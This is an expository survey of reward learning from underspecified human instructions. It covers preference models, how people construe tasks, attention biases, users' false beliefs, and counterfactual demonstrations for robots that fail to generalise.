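# How People Interpret Underspecified Preferences When They Teach a Learning Agent

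## What a user's instructions leave open

People teach robots and software agents by telling them what to do, showing them, or choosing between behaviours the agents propose. Reward learning, a part of machine learning, turns this input into a description of what the person wants, so that the agent can act well in situations the person never mentioned. The input nearly always leaves out some of what the person wants. Researchers call a preference underspecified when an instruction, example or choice does not settle how some aspect of the situation should count. Work on the problem draws on robotics, psychology and economics, where researchers were estimating preferences from observed choices decades before roboticists did.

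Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a household robot trained at the factory on ceramic and metal mugs. Its owner, whose mug is glass, says "get my mug", and the robot crashes. Some owners would want the robot to treat the glass mug like any other mug. Others would call the glass object a cup, so when they ask for a mug, the material is part of the request. Both kinds of owner give the same instruction, and nobody at the factory can know in advance which kind will buy the robot.

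Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that roboticists confuse these three problems. If two mugs are on the shelf, "my mug" is ambiguous because the words fit both. If the cupboard is shut, the robot is uncertain what is inside, but it can open the door and look. If a glass vessel has a handle, whether it counts as a mug is vague because the concept has no sharp boundary. Looking more closely at the vessel won't settle the question, because the answer depends on where this owner would draw the boundary.

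Such omissions are common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to pass on a fully specified instruction through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports on agents that search the web and write long answers. For a large share of queries, the answers covered less of what the user needed when a single key detail was missing, although the citations stayed just as accurate. According to *CLARA* (2026), the vision-language models that now steer household robots often act on an ambiguous request as if it were complete.

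### Rewards, demonstrations and choices

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. A *reward function* scores situations or behaviours by how well they serve what the user wants. The *intended reward* is the reward function the user has in mind, which may differ from the one the factory used to train the robot. The score depends on *features*, which are describable aspects of a situation or behaviour, such as an object's colour. A feature is *task-relevant* for a user if changing it should change what the agent does or how its behaviour scores, and *task-irrelevant* otherwise. The mug's material is therefore relevant for one owner but not for another.

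Most of the robot studies assume that the reward is linear, that is, a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. For a behaviour ξ (a whole path of the robot's arm, say) with k features:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here φ₁(ξ) is the amount of the first feature in the behaviour, added up over its steps, and w₁ is how much the user wants it. A weight of zero means the user is indifferent, and a negative weight means the user wants less of it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate an arm carrying a cup of coffee, with four features that matter: its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright the cup stays. They add an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors, with true weights of zero. The linear form cannot express "keep away from the laptop, but only when the cup is full" unless somebody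 makes that combination a feature of its own.

The robot does not know the weights and has to infer them from what people do. A *demonstration* is an example of the wanted behaviour, performed by a person. The usual model says that people tend towards behaviours with high reward but make mistakes, and that they choose each behaviour with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward:

P(ξ) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′)), with the sum running over every behaviour ξ′ the person could have shown

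The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best path. If three possible paths have rewards 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 demonstrates them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3, the probability of the best path rises to about 0.95. With β = 0, each path has a probability of one third, so the demonstration carries no information about the rewards.

A *preference query* shows two options and asks which the user prefers. The standard model for the answer is the Bradley-Terry formula, here with β set to 1:

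P(user picks A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The usual reward models for chatbots use the same formula, with written replies in place of robot paths.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, unify the two models by treating each kind of input as a choice from a set of options, where only the set differs. A person answering a query sees both options, but a person giving a demonstration chooses from everything they might have done, which nobody lists. They warn that a wrong guess about that set can spoil the inference. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still starts from this choice model and also applies it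 to corrections and to switching the robot off.

Economists derive the same exponential rule without assuming that anybody makes mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which each person always takes the option that is best for him or her, but the observer misses some of what the person takes into account. If the missing part follows a certain bell-shaped distribution, the choices look random to the observer, in the proportions given by the exponential rule. A low β then means that much of what moved the person lies outside the observer's list of features. This is the more natural reading for the mug owner, who is not making a mistake by refusing the glass.

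### Why one answer cannot settle the weights

Suppose the robot tracks whether a drinking vessel is ceramic and whether it has a handle. It offers the owner a ceramic mug with a handle (option A, which scores 1 on both features) or a glass tumbler without one (option B, which scores 0 on both), and the owner picks A. If the owner cares only about ceramic, with weights (2, 0), then A scores 2 and B scores 0, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.88. The probability is the same if the owner cares only about handles, with weights (0, 2), or about both equally, with weights (1, 1).

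A robot that gave each of these three owners a probability of one third before the answer still does so afterward. Repeating the question doesn't help, because even with enough repetitions the robot could learn only that the two weights add up to 2, not what each one is. Even weights of (5, −3), which describe an owner who dislikes handles, fit the answers.

A better question separates the two features. Option C is a ceramic beaker without a handle, and option D is a glass mug with one.

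| Weights (ceramic, handle) | Chance of picking A over B | Chance of picking C over D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

If the owner now picks the beaker, the chance that only ceramic matters rises from 33% to 59%, and the chance that only the handle matters falls to 8%. The chance that both matter stays at 33%. One well-chosen question therefore helps but doesn't settle what the owner wants.

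Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) note in *Masked IRL* that each choice between two options carries at most one bit of information about the person's reward, which is why methods that rely on such choices often need thousands of queries. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the answer records which option won, but not which aspects decided the choice or how much each one counted.

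A demonstration rules out more possibilities than a single choice does, because the person has passed over so many alternatives. But like a choice, it can still fit several different preferences. Hwang and colleagues describe a robot arm that carries a mug to a person along a path that bends around a laptop. The teacher may have wanted the arm to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or both, but a preference for curved paths would explain the demonstration equally well.

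More data would not fix this by itself. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that several reward functions can fit the same source of data equally well even when the data are unlimited. They also point out that this doesn't matter if every reward function that fits leads to the same behaviour, because the agent can then use any of them. In a kitchen where every vessel is either a ceramic mug with a handle or a glass tumbler without one, all three owners above want the robot to bring the same thing. Once a glass mug appears, they no longer all want the same thing, and the robot's choice of reward function matters.

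Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that fits a person's behaviour but misleads: the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses each action in each situation. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it mixes what the person wants with what they expect to happen next in that particular environment, so it can predict the wrong behaviour once the environment works differently. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that rewards can be identified, up to a constant, by observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough. Those results concern rewards that may take any value in any situation. A linear reward with a handful of features is much more constrained, and it is usually ambiguous because two features always occurred together, as in the kitchen example.

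### New scenes and different wishes

When a trained robot fails in a new home, the scene may differ from those in training, as when the mug is glass, or the user may want something other than what the trained reward scores. Peng and colleagues call the first a *state shift* and the second a *reward shift*. In their example of a reward shift, the task is "get the fruit", but the factory trained the robot on "get the apples" and this user means "get any fruit". The word "shift" is a little misleading because the user need not have changed their mind. In this example, the trained reward was narrower than what the user wanted from the start.

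These two problems need different fixes. If the owner wants the glass mug handled like the others, the factory gave the robot the right goal, and it only needs practice with glass. If the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup rather than a mug, that practice would only make the robot better at bringing the wrong object.

A reward shift can also stay hidden for a long time. A user who would take any fruit is happy with a robot trained on apples as long as the bowl holds apples. The difference shows only when the bowl holds just oranges, and then it looks as if the robot can't cope with oranges. Peng and colleagues assume that neither the robot nor the user knows beforehand what has shifted. That seems right for the user too, since someone who watches a robot crash into the coffee table has no particular reason to suspect that the glass was the cause.

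### Three reasons for silence

The owner said nothing about material. The simplest explanation is that the owner does not care about it, in which case the robot should ignore it.

The owner may also care about something but not attend to it while teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot learns to keep the cup level but goes uncomfortably near the laptop. In their model, each feature has a reward weight for the person's preference about it and an attention weight for how strongly the demonstrations reflect that preference. The model multiplies the two, so the product is zero if either is zero, and indifference and inattention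 look the same from the demonstrations alone.

A user may also leave out a feature because they never imagined it could vary. In a small pilot by Peng and colleagues, three of five participants did this. Given a task such as putting an object on the blue pan, they marked the target's colour as relevant but left out its shape, because it did not occur to them that the target might be something other than the pan in front of them. Experts do this too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, and the robot later drives into it.

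In conversation, people read meaning into what a speaker leaves out. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. That inference works only if the speaker had the alternative in mind, and the engineer did not have lava in mind. Her training map had no lava, so a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead the robot along the same path there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue that the robot should treat the two as equally likely, whichever one she wrote down, and plan cautiously when it meets lava.

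Economists who study contracts would add the knowing omission, a gap that someone leaves on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for rotten peas. The parties may not have thought of these cases, or they may have decided that spelling them out was not worth the effort. A knowing omission is probably the easiest gap for an agent to close by asking, since the person already has the answer.

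The other kinds of silence need different responses. An indifferent user can say so if asked. An inattentive user has a preference but needs a reminder of the feature. A user who never pictured the variation may have to see it before forming a view, so a question that only names the feature could get a poor answer.

How well asking works depends on the people who answer. Peng and colleagues' main study, with twenty participants, asked whether people pick out the features that matter by considering the goal or treat all features alike. People's answers will also be incomplete, which raises the question of what an agent should do when an answer covers some features and leaves out others.

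## How people pick out what matters for a goal

Psychologists studied how people pick out the relevant parts of a situation long before roboticists did. In most of their experiments, people plan their own actions or reflect on past events rather than teach a machine. The results still matter for teaching, because people are unlikely to mention a feature they did not have in mind.

### Planning with part of the picture

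Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people simplify their mental picture of a task when they plan, as well as examining only some sequences of moves. They call such a simplified picture a *construal*. A chess player, for example, might think about how a few pieces interact and ignore the rest. Older theories of planning, such as Newell and Simon's work on problem solving, assume that a planner holds a complete picture of the task and saves effort only by limiting which moves to examine, like a chess player who takes in the whole board but thinks only a few moves ahead.

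In their theory, a task contains cause-effect relations, such as the couch stopping a person who walks into it. A construal is a subset of these relations. The planner finds the best plan for this simplified task and then follows it in the real one, where the omitted relations still have their effects. Someone pulling a coffee table across the living room might think about how the table moves, forget the couch, and back into it.

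Formally, each relation φᵢ gives a probability for every possible next situation s′, given the current situation s and the action a. A construal c multiplies the relations it contains:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), with the product running over the relations in c

If the planner leaves out the couch, its factor drops out of the product, and in the simplified task people can walk straight through it. The value of a construal, which Ho and colleagues call the value of representation (VOR), is

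VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan under the construal, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of relations in the construal. The formula subtracts one unit for each relation to represent the effort of keeping it in mind.

Suppose someone wants to cross a room and open the window, and each step costs 1. The straight route takes six steps and the route along the wall takes eight. Boxes lie across the straight route, and climbing over them takes as long as six more steps. An armchair stands in a corner, away from both routes. The person can think about the boxes, the armchair, both or neither:

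| What the person thinks about | Planned route | Real length in steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Straight | 12 | −12 |
| Boxes | Along the wall | 8 | −8 − 1 = −9 |
| Armchair | Straight | 12 | −12 − 1 = −13 |
| Boxes and armchair | Along the wall | 8 | −8 − 2 = −10 |

Thinking about the boxes is worthwhile because it takes 1 unit of effort and saves four steps, while thinking about the armchair takes the same effort and saves none. If the person wanted something from the corner of the same room instead, the armchair would be in the way and the boxes might not matter.

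The theory also predicts that people overlook things that matter only a little. Suppose the boxes are low, and climbing over them takes the same time as 2.5 steps. The straight route then takes 8.5 steps, so the route by the wall is only half a step quicker. Because thinking about the boxes carries a penalty of 1, which is more than the half step it saves, the best construal leaves them out. Someone with this construal would probably not mention the boxes when directing a robot across the room.

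To turn these values into predictions, Ho and colleagues assume that people choose a construal with a probability proportional to exp(VOR/0.1). This is the same exponential rule as in the reward models, and dividing by 0.1 makes it strongly favor construals with higher VOR. In the room with the high boxes, thinking about the boxes alone has a VOR 1 higher than the next best construal, so it is about 22,000 times as likely. The predicted awareness of an object is the sum of the probabilities of all construals that contain it, which is almost 1 for the boxes and almost 0 for the armchair.

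To find the best construal, a computer has to make a plan for every subset of the relations (128 subsets for seven obstacles) and try each plan on the real task, which is far more work than solving the full task once. Ho and colleagues don't suggest that people search this way, and they leave open how people find good construals. Their theory describes what a person would attend to if they chose perfectly, and the experiments test how close people come.

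### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, and participants could see the whole maze at once. After each maze, they saw it again with the obstacles highlighted one at a time, and rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale. Since every obstacle had the same colour, an obstacle's relevance depended mainly on its position relative to the start and the goal.

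As the theory predicted, obstacles with higher predicted awareness received higher ratings. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, ratings were 0.13 higher on average for each standard deviation of predicted awareness. The result held in a second experiment with 162 participants, in which the obstacles became invisible at the first step but still blocked the way, so people had to plan the whole route beforehand.

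People's ratings of their own past awareness are weak evidence, because a participant who remembers walking past an obstacle may conclude that they must have been aware of it. Ho and colleagues therefore built four "critical" mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one, like the boxes in the room, which a person walking along the wall never goes near. After each maze, 78 participants saw a green obstacle and a yellow one, only one of which had been in the maze, and said which it was and how sure they were. An increase of one standard deviation in the theory's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

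Other explanations also predict that people remember some obstacles better than others. People might mentally simulate routes from the start and remember the obstacles they bumped into, which would make their awareness a by-product of planning. They might also remember whatever was close to the start, the goal or their own path. Ho and colleagues put ten such alternatives into one statistical model, along with a version of their own predictor that lets people revise the construal as they go. They then removed each predictor in turn and measured how much worse the model fitted, using a standard score of misfit (the Akaike information criterion).

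| Measure | Worse fit without the construal predictor | Worse fit without the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 499 | 1,080 (distance to the path taken) |
| Awareness, obstacles hidden while moving | 280 | 508 (distance to the path taken) |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 (distance to the path taken) |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 (distance to the path taken) |
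| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 9 (distance to the centre) |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the experiments differ in size. In the ordinary mazes, how close people had come to something best predicted whether they reported noticing it, and its relevance to the goal improved the prediction. In the critical mazes, which separate closeness from relevance, relevance was clearly the better predictor.

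Two other groups answered the same recall questions without having planned a route. In one, 88 people looked at the same mazes for as long as the planners had, but only to watch for a red dot that might appear. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the exact path a planner had taken. The theory still helped to predict the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues controlled for the answers of these two groups. Its coefficient for accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58, but its coefficient for confidence fell from 0.10 to 0.04, so much of people's confidence seems to come from looking at the maze and moving through it.

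In the last experiments, which did not rely on memory, participants saw only the start and the goal, and had to uncover obstacles one at a time by moving the mouse over the maze before setting off. They were more likely to uncover obstacles that were relevant according to the theory, and they looked at them for longer.

These results are good evidence that people pick out what matters for their goal when they plan, but less direct evidence about teaching. The participants planned their own moves, and nobody asked them whether an obstacle would matter to another agent, which is closer to the question Peng and colleagues asked in their 2023 robot study. The theory is also about which facts people keep in mind, and it holds their wishes fixed, since the simplified task has the same utility function as the real one. It could explain why an owner forgets to warn the robot about the couch, but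 it doesn't address whether the owner minds drinking from glass.

### Which alternatives come to mind

To judge whether a feature matters, a person usually has to imagine it being different. Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that people mostly build such alternatives after an event, from similar memories or imagination. In one example, a restaurant guest tastes the soup and winces. If a second guest then tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry, an onlooker isn't surprised. The onlooker need not have predicted the second reaction, because it brings the first to mind and seems normal in comparison.

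People easily imagine some features of an event being different and hold others fixed. Kahneman and Miller call the first kind mutable. A traveller who reached the gate just as the plane left can say "I almost caught the flight", while one who came half an hour late cannot, because arriving five minutes earlier is a smaller change than arriving thirty minutes earlier.

People seem to imagine changing the unusual features of an event more readily than the routine ones. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1982 with a story in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck through a red light and kills Mr. Jones in his car. In one version, Mr. Jones had left work at the normal time but taken an unusual route. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants completed the thought "If only..." as his family might have. Either a different time or a different route would have saved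 him, but more than 80% of the answers that mentioned one of the two changed the unusual one back to normal.

A larger, more recent test supports a related finding about regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two pre-registered studies, with 684 participants in total, in which people again associated more regret with a bad outcome when it followed from an exception to a routine than when it followed from the routine itself.

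If people think about robots in the same way, an owner who watches a robot crash will look first for something unusual in the scene. This would help an owner who has just bought a glass mug after years of using ceramic ones. An owner who has always used glass would be more likely to overlook the mug, because it is unusual only compared with the factory's training data. This is a conjecture, since neither set of experiments involved robots.

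Wording can change which features people think of as changeable. "It was Tom who set fire to the hotel" encourages listeners to take the fire for granted and think of other culprits. "It was a hotel that Tom set on fire" encourages them to think of other things he might have burned. Kahneman and Miller suggest more generally that drawing attention to an attribute makes people imagine more variation in it. A question about the mug's material could therefore help an owner who never pictured a glass mug, but it could also prompt an opinion about a feature the owner would otherwise have ignored.

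The form of the question also affects what people treat as important. Kahneman and Miller report an experiment with two bets, a 31/36 chance of winning $3 and a 7/36 chance of winning $13. People who chose between the bets picked each about equally often. But when people rated how attractive the bets were on a 20-point scale, the $3 bet received 12.1 and the $13 bet 6.5. Their explanation is that someone rating a single bet compares it with others for the same prize, so the probability of winning dominates the rating.

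In an example from Slovic, people rated a 7/36 chance of winning $9 at 9.4, but rated the same bet at 14.4 when it also carried a 29/36 chance of losing five cents. The second bet is strictly worse, but it looks very good compared with other bets that can lose, while the first looks mediocre compared with other bets that can only win. So when an agent learns from people, their ratings and their answers to preference queries can give different weights to the same features, even if their wishes have not changed.

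Goals also affect how people group things. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". The members of such a category need not look alike, and the category is much less well established in memory than "fruit" or "furniture". In later experiments, Barsalou found that things are more typical of an ad hoc category the closer they are to an ideal that serves the goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, though hardly any food has none. People here judged by what would be best for the goal, whereas people in the accident study went by what usually happens.

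An owner who says "mug" may mean the ordinary kitchen category or one made up for the occasion, such as things that will keep coffee hot on a train. A lid matters mainly for the second. An agent that generalizes by resemblance to the mugs it has seen will do badly on a made-up category like this. The owner may also not have decided exactly what belongs in it and have to work that out when asked.

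People who watch a robot also compare what it does with what they expected. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) studies the reverse of the owner's problem, in which a robot shows people its reward function through examples. If a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, anyone who expected it to go straight through will conclude that its reward function penalizes mud at least as much as two steps, but will not know how much more.

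In the next scene, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. Someone who has seen the first detour may well expect another, but the robot goes straight through because its reward is −3 for mud and −1 for each step. The person can then conclude that mud is no worse than four extra steps. The second path is informative because it differs from the one the person expected. A standard method of choosing examples would miss this because it compares the robot's path only with paths that change one action and then continue as the robot would. One such path steps aside from the mud and then goes through mud anyway, which no sensible person would expect.

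Lee and colleagues tested their method online with 216 participants and three tasks. They told participants which features counted, but drew them as abstract shapes so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, such as that mud is unpleasant. After watching five or seven examples of a task, participants predicted the robot's path in new scenes. Examples chosen against people's expectations raised the share of correct predictions in hard scenes from 37% to 44%, but lowered it in easy scenes from 90% to 83%. The overall difference was not significant, and participants found that these examples took more effort to understand.

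This is modest support. Lee and colleagues simulated the routes participants expected, rather than asking about them, by sampling reward functions that fit the examples so far and computing the best path under each. If people's real expectations differ from the simulated ones, which seems likely for at least some people, the study understates how useful it is to know what people expect.

### Habit and salience

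Two drivers may both want to arrive safely, but one from North Dakota has probably learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. Visual attention also has an effect, since an orange traffic cone catches the eye whether or not it is in the way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds learned biases and visual attention to the theory of construals, citing experiments in which they shifted people's construals away from the ideal.

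Their model gives each construal C a bonus or a penalty, H(C), on top of its value:

P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + H(C))

H is the sum of the bias weights of the objects in the construal. The weights are positive for objects that the person tends to notice and negative for objects that they tend to ignore. In the room with the high boxes, suppose the person's weight for boxes is −5, perhaps because the boxes in their home are always empty and easy to push aside. Thinking about the boxes alone is now worth −9 − 5 = −14, and thinking about nothing is worth −12. Under this formula, the person ignores the boxes about 88% of the time and walks straight into them. If climbing over the boxes took as long as twenty steps, ignoring them would be worth −26, and the person would almost always notice them despite the habit.

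Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that has to pass two patches of ice. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a parked car, which ends the trip. Ice itself carries no penalty, but a car on it has a 0.4 probability of slipping to one side and may hit something. A driver with unlimited attention avoids both patches. A driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a weight of −100 drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

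An observer who doesn't allow for inattention might conclude that these drivers like ice, or at least don't mind it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this interpretation with inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way of inferring a reward from demonstrations, which assumes that the person knows the whole task. They generated 100 trips by an inattentive driver with a weight of −10, then gave the method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. In that scenario, even the best-fitting bonus reproduced the driver's behavior poorly. The original driver used two ice patches between the cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver used the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

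Their own method infers the biases from the trips. For each possible set of bias weights, it calculates how probable the observed trips would be, considering every construal the driver might have had, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did worse on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver attends to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely changes their behaviour and the trips contain little evidence of it. In a second test, which used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads and 215 simulated drivers, about 12 minutes of driving per driver were enough to recover the biases.

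Every driver whose biases the method estimated was a computer program built on the same theory, so the results don't show that it works on people. The method also assumes the reward is known, whereas an agent that learns from its owner has the harder task of finding out what the owner wants and what they overlook at the same time. Merker and colleagues address this joint problem more simply with attention weights, but the weights don't explain where the inattention comes from.

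### False beliefs about how the machine works

Someone can also treat a feature as relevant because they are wrong about what will happen. If an owner mistakenly believes that a robot's gripper crushes glass, they will steer it towards ceramic mugs, and the robot may infer that they prefer ceramic. The owner would be just as happy with an unbroken glass mug.

Gong and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that reward learning usually assumes people have correct beliefs about the robot's world. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing such beliefs changes the feedback people give. Their 211 participants, most of them undergraduates, helped plan paths for an elf called Elfie, who had to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Participants never saw Elfie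 carry out a plan, so they could not correct their beliefs by watching what happened.

The goal was the same for everyone. The ground looked either grassy or icy, and participants were then randomly assigned to read either that it was stable and the edges were safe, or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge. Then they gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two paths, correcting a path by dragging points on it, and interrupting a path by placing obstacles so that Elfie had to plan again from there. Shaheen and colleagues scored all three by how closely the resulting paths resembled the best paths for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

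On the grassy maps, participants who read the safe text rated the risk of slipping 1.3 standard deviations lower than those who read the danger text, and on the icy maps 0.9 lower. Their feedback also favoured paths nearer the edge, by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. Shaheen and colleagues estimate how much of this difference ran through the rated risk:

| Ground shown | Effect through rated risk (95% interval) | Remaining effect of the text |
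|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The overall effect is solid because participants were randomly assigned their text. The split between the two columns is less certain because nobody can randomly assign beliefs. The remaining effect may come from beliefs that the single five-point question did not measure. Some participants may also have taken the text as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, although Shaheen and colleagues worded it as a description of the ground to avoid this. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so an agent probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of choices.

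Strictly speaking, no participant had a false belief, because there was no real ground for the beliefs to be wrong about. Shaheen and colleagues also did not train an agent on the feedback. Evidence that false beliefs distort the learned reward comes from simulation. In one experiment in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), the simulated user of a small grid world confused the effects of the controls, so their demonstrations made sense only in light of that confusion. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover what the user wanted, but a learner that first estimated the user's mistaken beliefs and then accounted for them recovered the reward accurately.

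The texts in the Elfie study were about as blunt as possible, and misconceptions about a real robot will often be subtler. Watching the robot act should correct some of them, but Shaheen and colleagues doubt that it would correct them all, because a cautious user may stop the robot whenever it approaches the edge and so never learn that the ground is firm.

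## Finding the change that would have made the agent succeed

An owner whose robot crashes on the way to a glass mug has seen it fail in one scene. Peng and colleagues also show the owner the same robot succeeding in almost the same scene, so that the owner can compare the two. They call this a *counterfactual demonstration*, which shows how the agent would have behaved if one or more features of the scene had been different.

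### How the search works

The robot cannot produce a successful run in the scene where it has just failed, so the user demonstrates the task once. The system then edits the picture of the starting scene, runs the unchanged policy on the edited picture, and compares the policy's actions with the user's. It tries other edits and keeps the smallest one that makes the actions match. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers look for the smallest edit to a picture that changes the classifier's label.

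Formally, Φ(s) is a list that describes the scene s: which objects i are present, and what value each of their features j has. An edit Δφ changes entries in this list, and an image editor or simulator turns the edited list back into a picture of a new scene, s_cf. The search solves

minimize Σ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s_cf)ᵢⱼ] over all edits Δφ, with the sum running over every object i and feature j

subject to |a_cf(t) − a_h(t)| < ε at every step t

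The term 1[…] equals 1 if the edit changed that feature and 0 if not, so the sum counts the changed features. The user's action at step t of the demonstration is a_h(t), the policy's action at the same step in the edited scene is a_cf(t), and ε is the tolerance. The bars denote the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. If the user moves the gripper 3 cm right and 1 cm forward, and the policy moves it 2.5 cm right and 1.2 cm forward, the distance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 cm. This step passes with a tolerance of 1 cm, but a single step outside the tolerance rules out the edit.

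The condition checks whether the policy's actions match the user's, not whether the policy succeeds. A policy that fetches the mug by a different route, or starts one step later, can therefore fail even though the user would be happy with it. Peng and colleagues mention distances between whole paths as an alternative, and some of these would allow for a late start.

Suppose that the owner's living room contains a clear glass mug and a coffee table, and that the list covers the mug's material, its colour and whether the table is there. The search might go like this:

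| Edit | Features changed | What the policy does | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Drives into the coffee table | No |
| Mug turned blue | 1 | Drives into the coffee table | No |
| Coffee table removed | 1 | Takes the same wrong route across the empty floor | No |
| Mug turned ceramic | 1 | Fetches the mug as the owner did | Yes |
| Mug turned ceramic and blue | 2 | Fetches the mug as the owner did | Yes |

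Removing the table prevents the crash, but the robot still goes the wrong way, so it helps to compare actions and not just look for crashes. Changing the mug to ceramic is enough by itself, so the edit with two changes is larger than necessary. Changing the mug to metal would work equally well and point to the same feature, since the factory trained the robot on both materials.

The system now shows the owner the failed run and the successful one, identifies the mug's material as the difference, and asks whether material should matter for the task. If the owner says no, the robot can train on copies of the demonstration with the mug redrawn in other materials. If the owner says yes, or if no edit produced a match, the robot has only the original demonstration to train on.

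### What only the user can say

The search shows that the policy depends on the mug's material, but not whether the task should depend on it. An owner who drinks tea only from glass and an owner who would take any mug could watch the same crash, give the same demonstration and see the same counterfactual. They would differ only in their answer when asked whether the material matters.

An owner who calls the glass object a cup would probably give a different demonstration, perhaps by driving past it to another shelf. The search would then look for an edit that makes the policy drive past the object too. So the counterfactual reflects what the owner wants, but only as far as one demonstration reveals it.

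Policies can also be sensitive to things that hardly any user would want to matter. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train a robot arm to pick up objects, and it succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. Changing the height of the table cut this to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. Someone who knew only the task would probably have guessed the reverse. A user can't be expected to find such a dependence unaided, but once the system has found it, the user can easily say that table height should not matter.

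### What the search needs

Peng and colleagues assume that the system has a list of which features can vary and what values they can take. The list can be incomplete, as long as it covers some of what affects the robot's behaviour. They also assume an editor that can change, add or remove any listed object. They tested the method in simulated environments, where both assumptions are easier to meet than in a cluttered home. But the search treats the policy as a black box and does not require information about which values appeared in the policy's training.

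The search also has to try many edits. One of the test environments, a simulated tabletop called VIMA, has 29 shapes and 81 colours. A single object can therefore change to 28 other shapes or 80 other colours, which gives 108 edits that change one feature. Another 28 × 80 = 2,240 edits change both. With two such objects, 216 edits change one feature and 16,144 change two. If each run took ten seconds, trying all the one-feature edits for a single object would take 18 minutes, and trying all the two-feature edits would take more than six hours.

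Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively and relied on "privileged access" to the ordering of the objects, which a robot in a real home would not have. As a shortcut, they removed each object first and tried other colours and shapes for it only if its absence changed what the policy did. This should work well for objects unrelated to the task, such as a cat. It helps less with the mug a robot is sent to fetch, because the robot will behave differently when the mug is missing, whether or not the mug's colour or shape matters.

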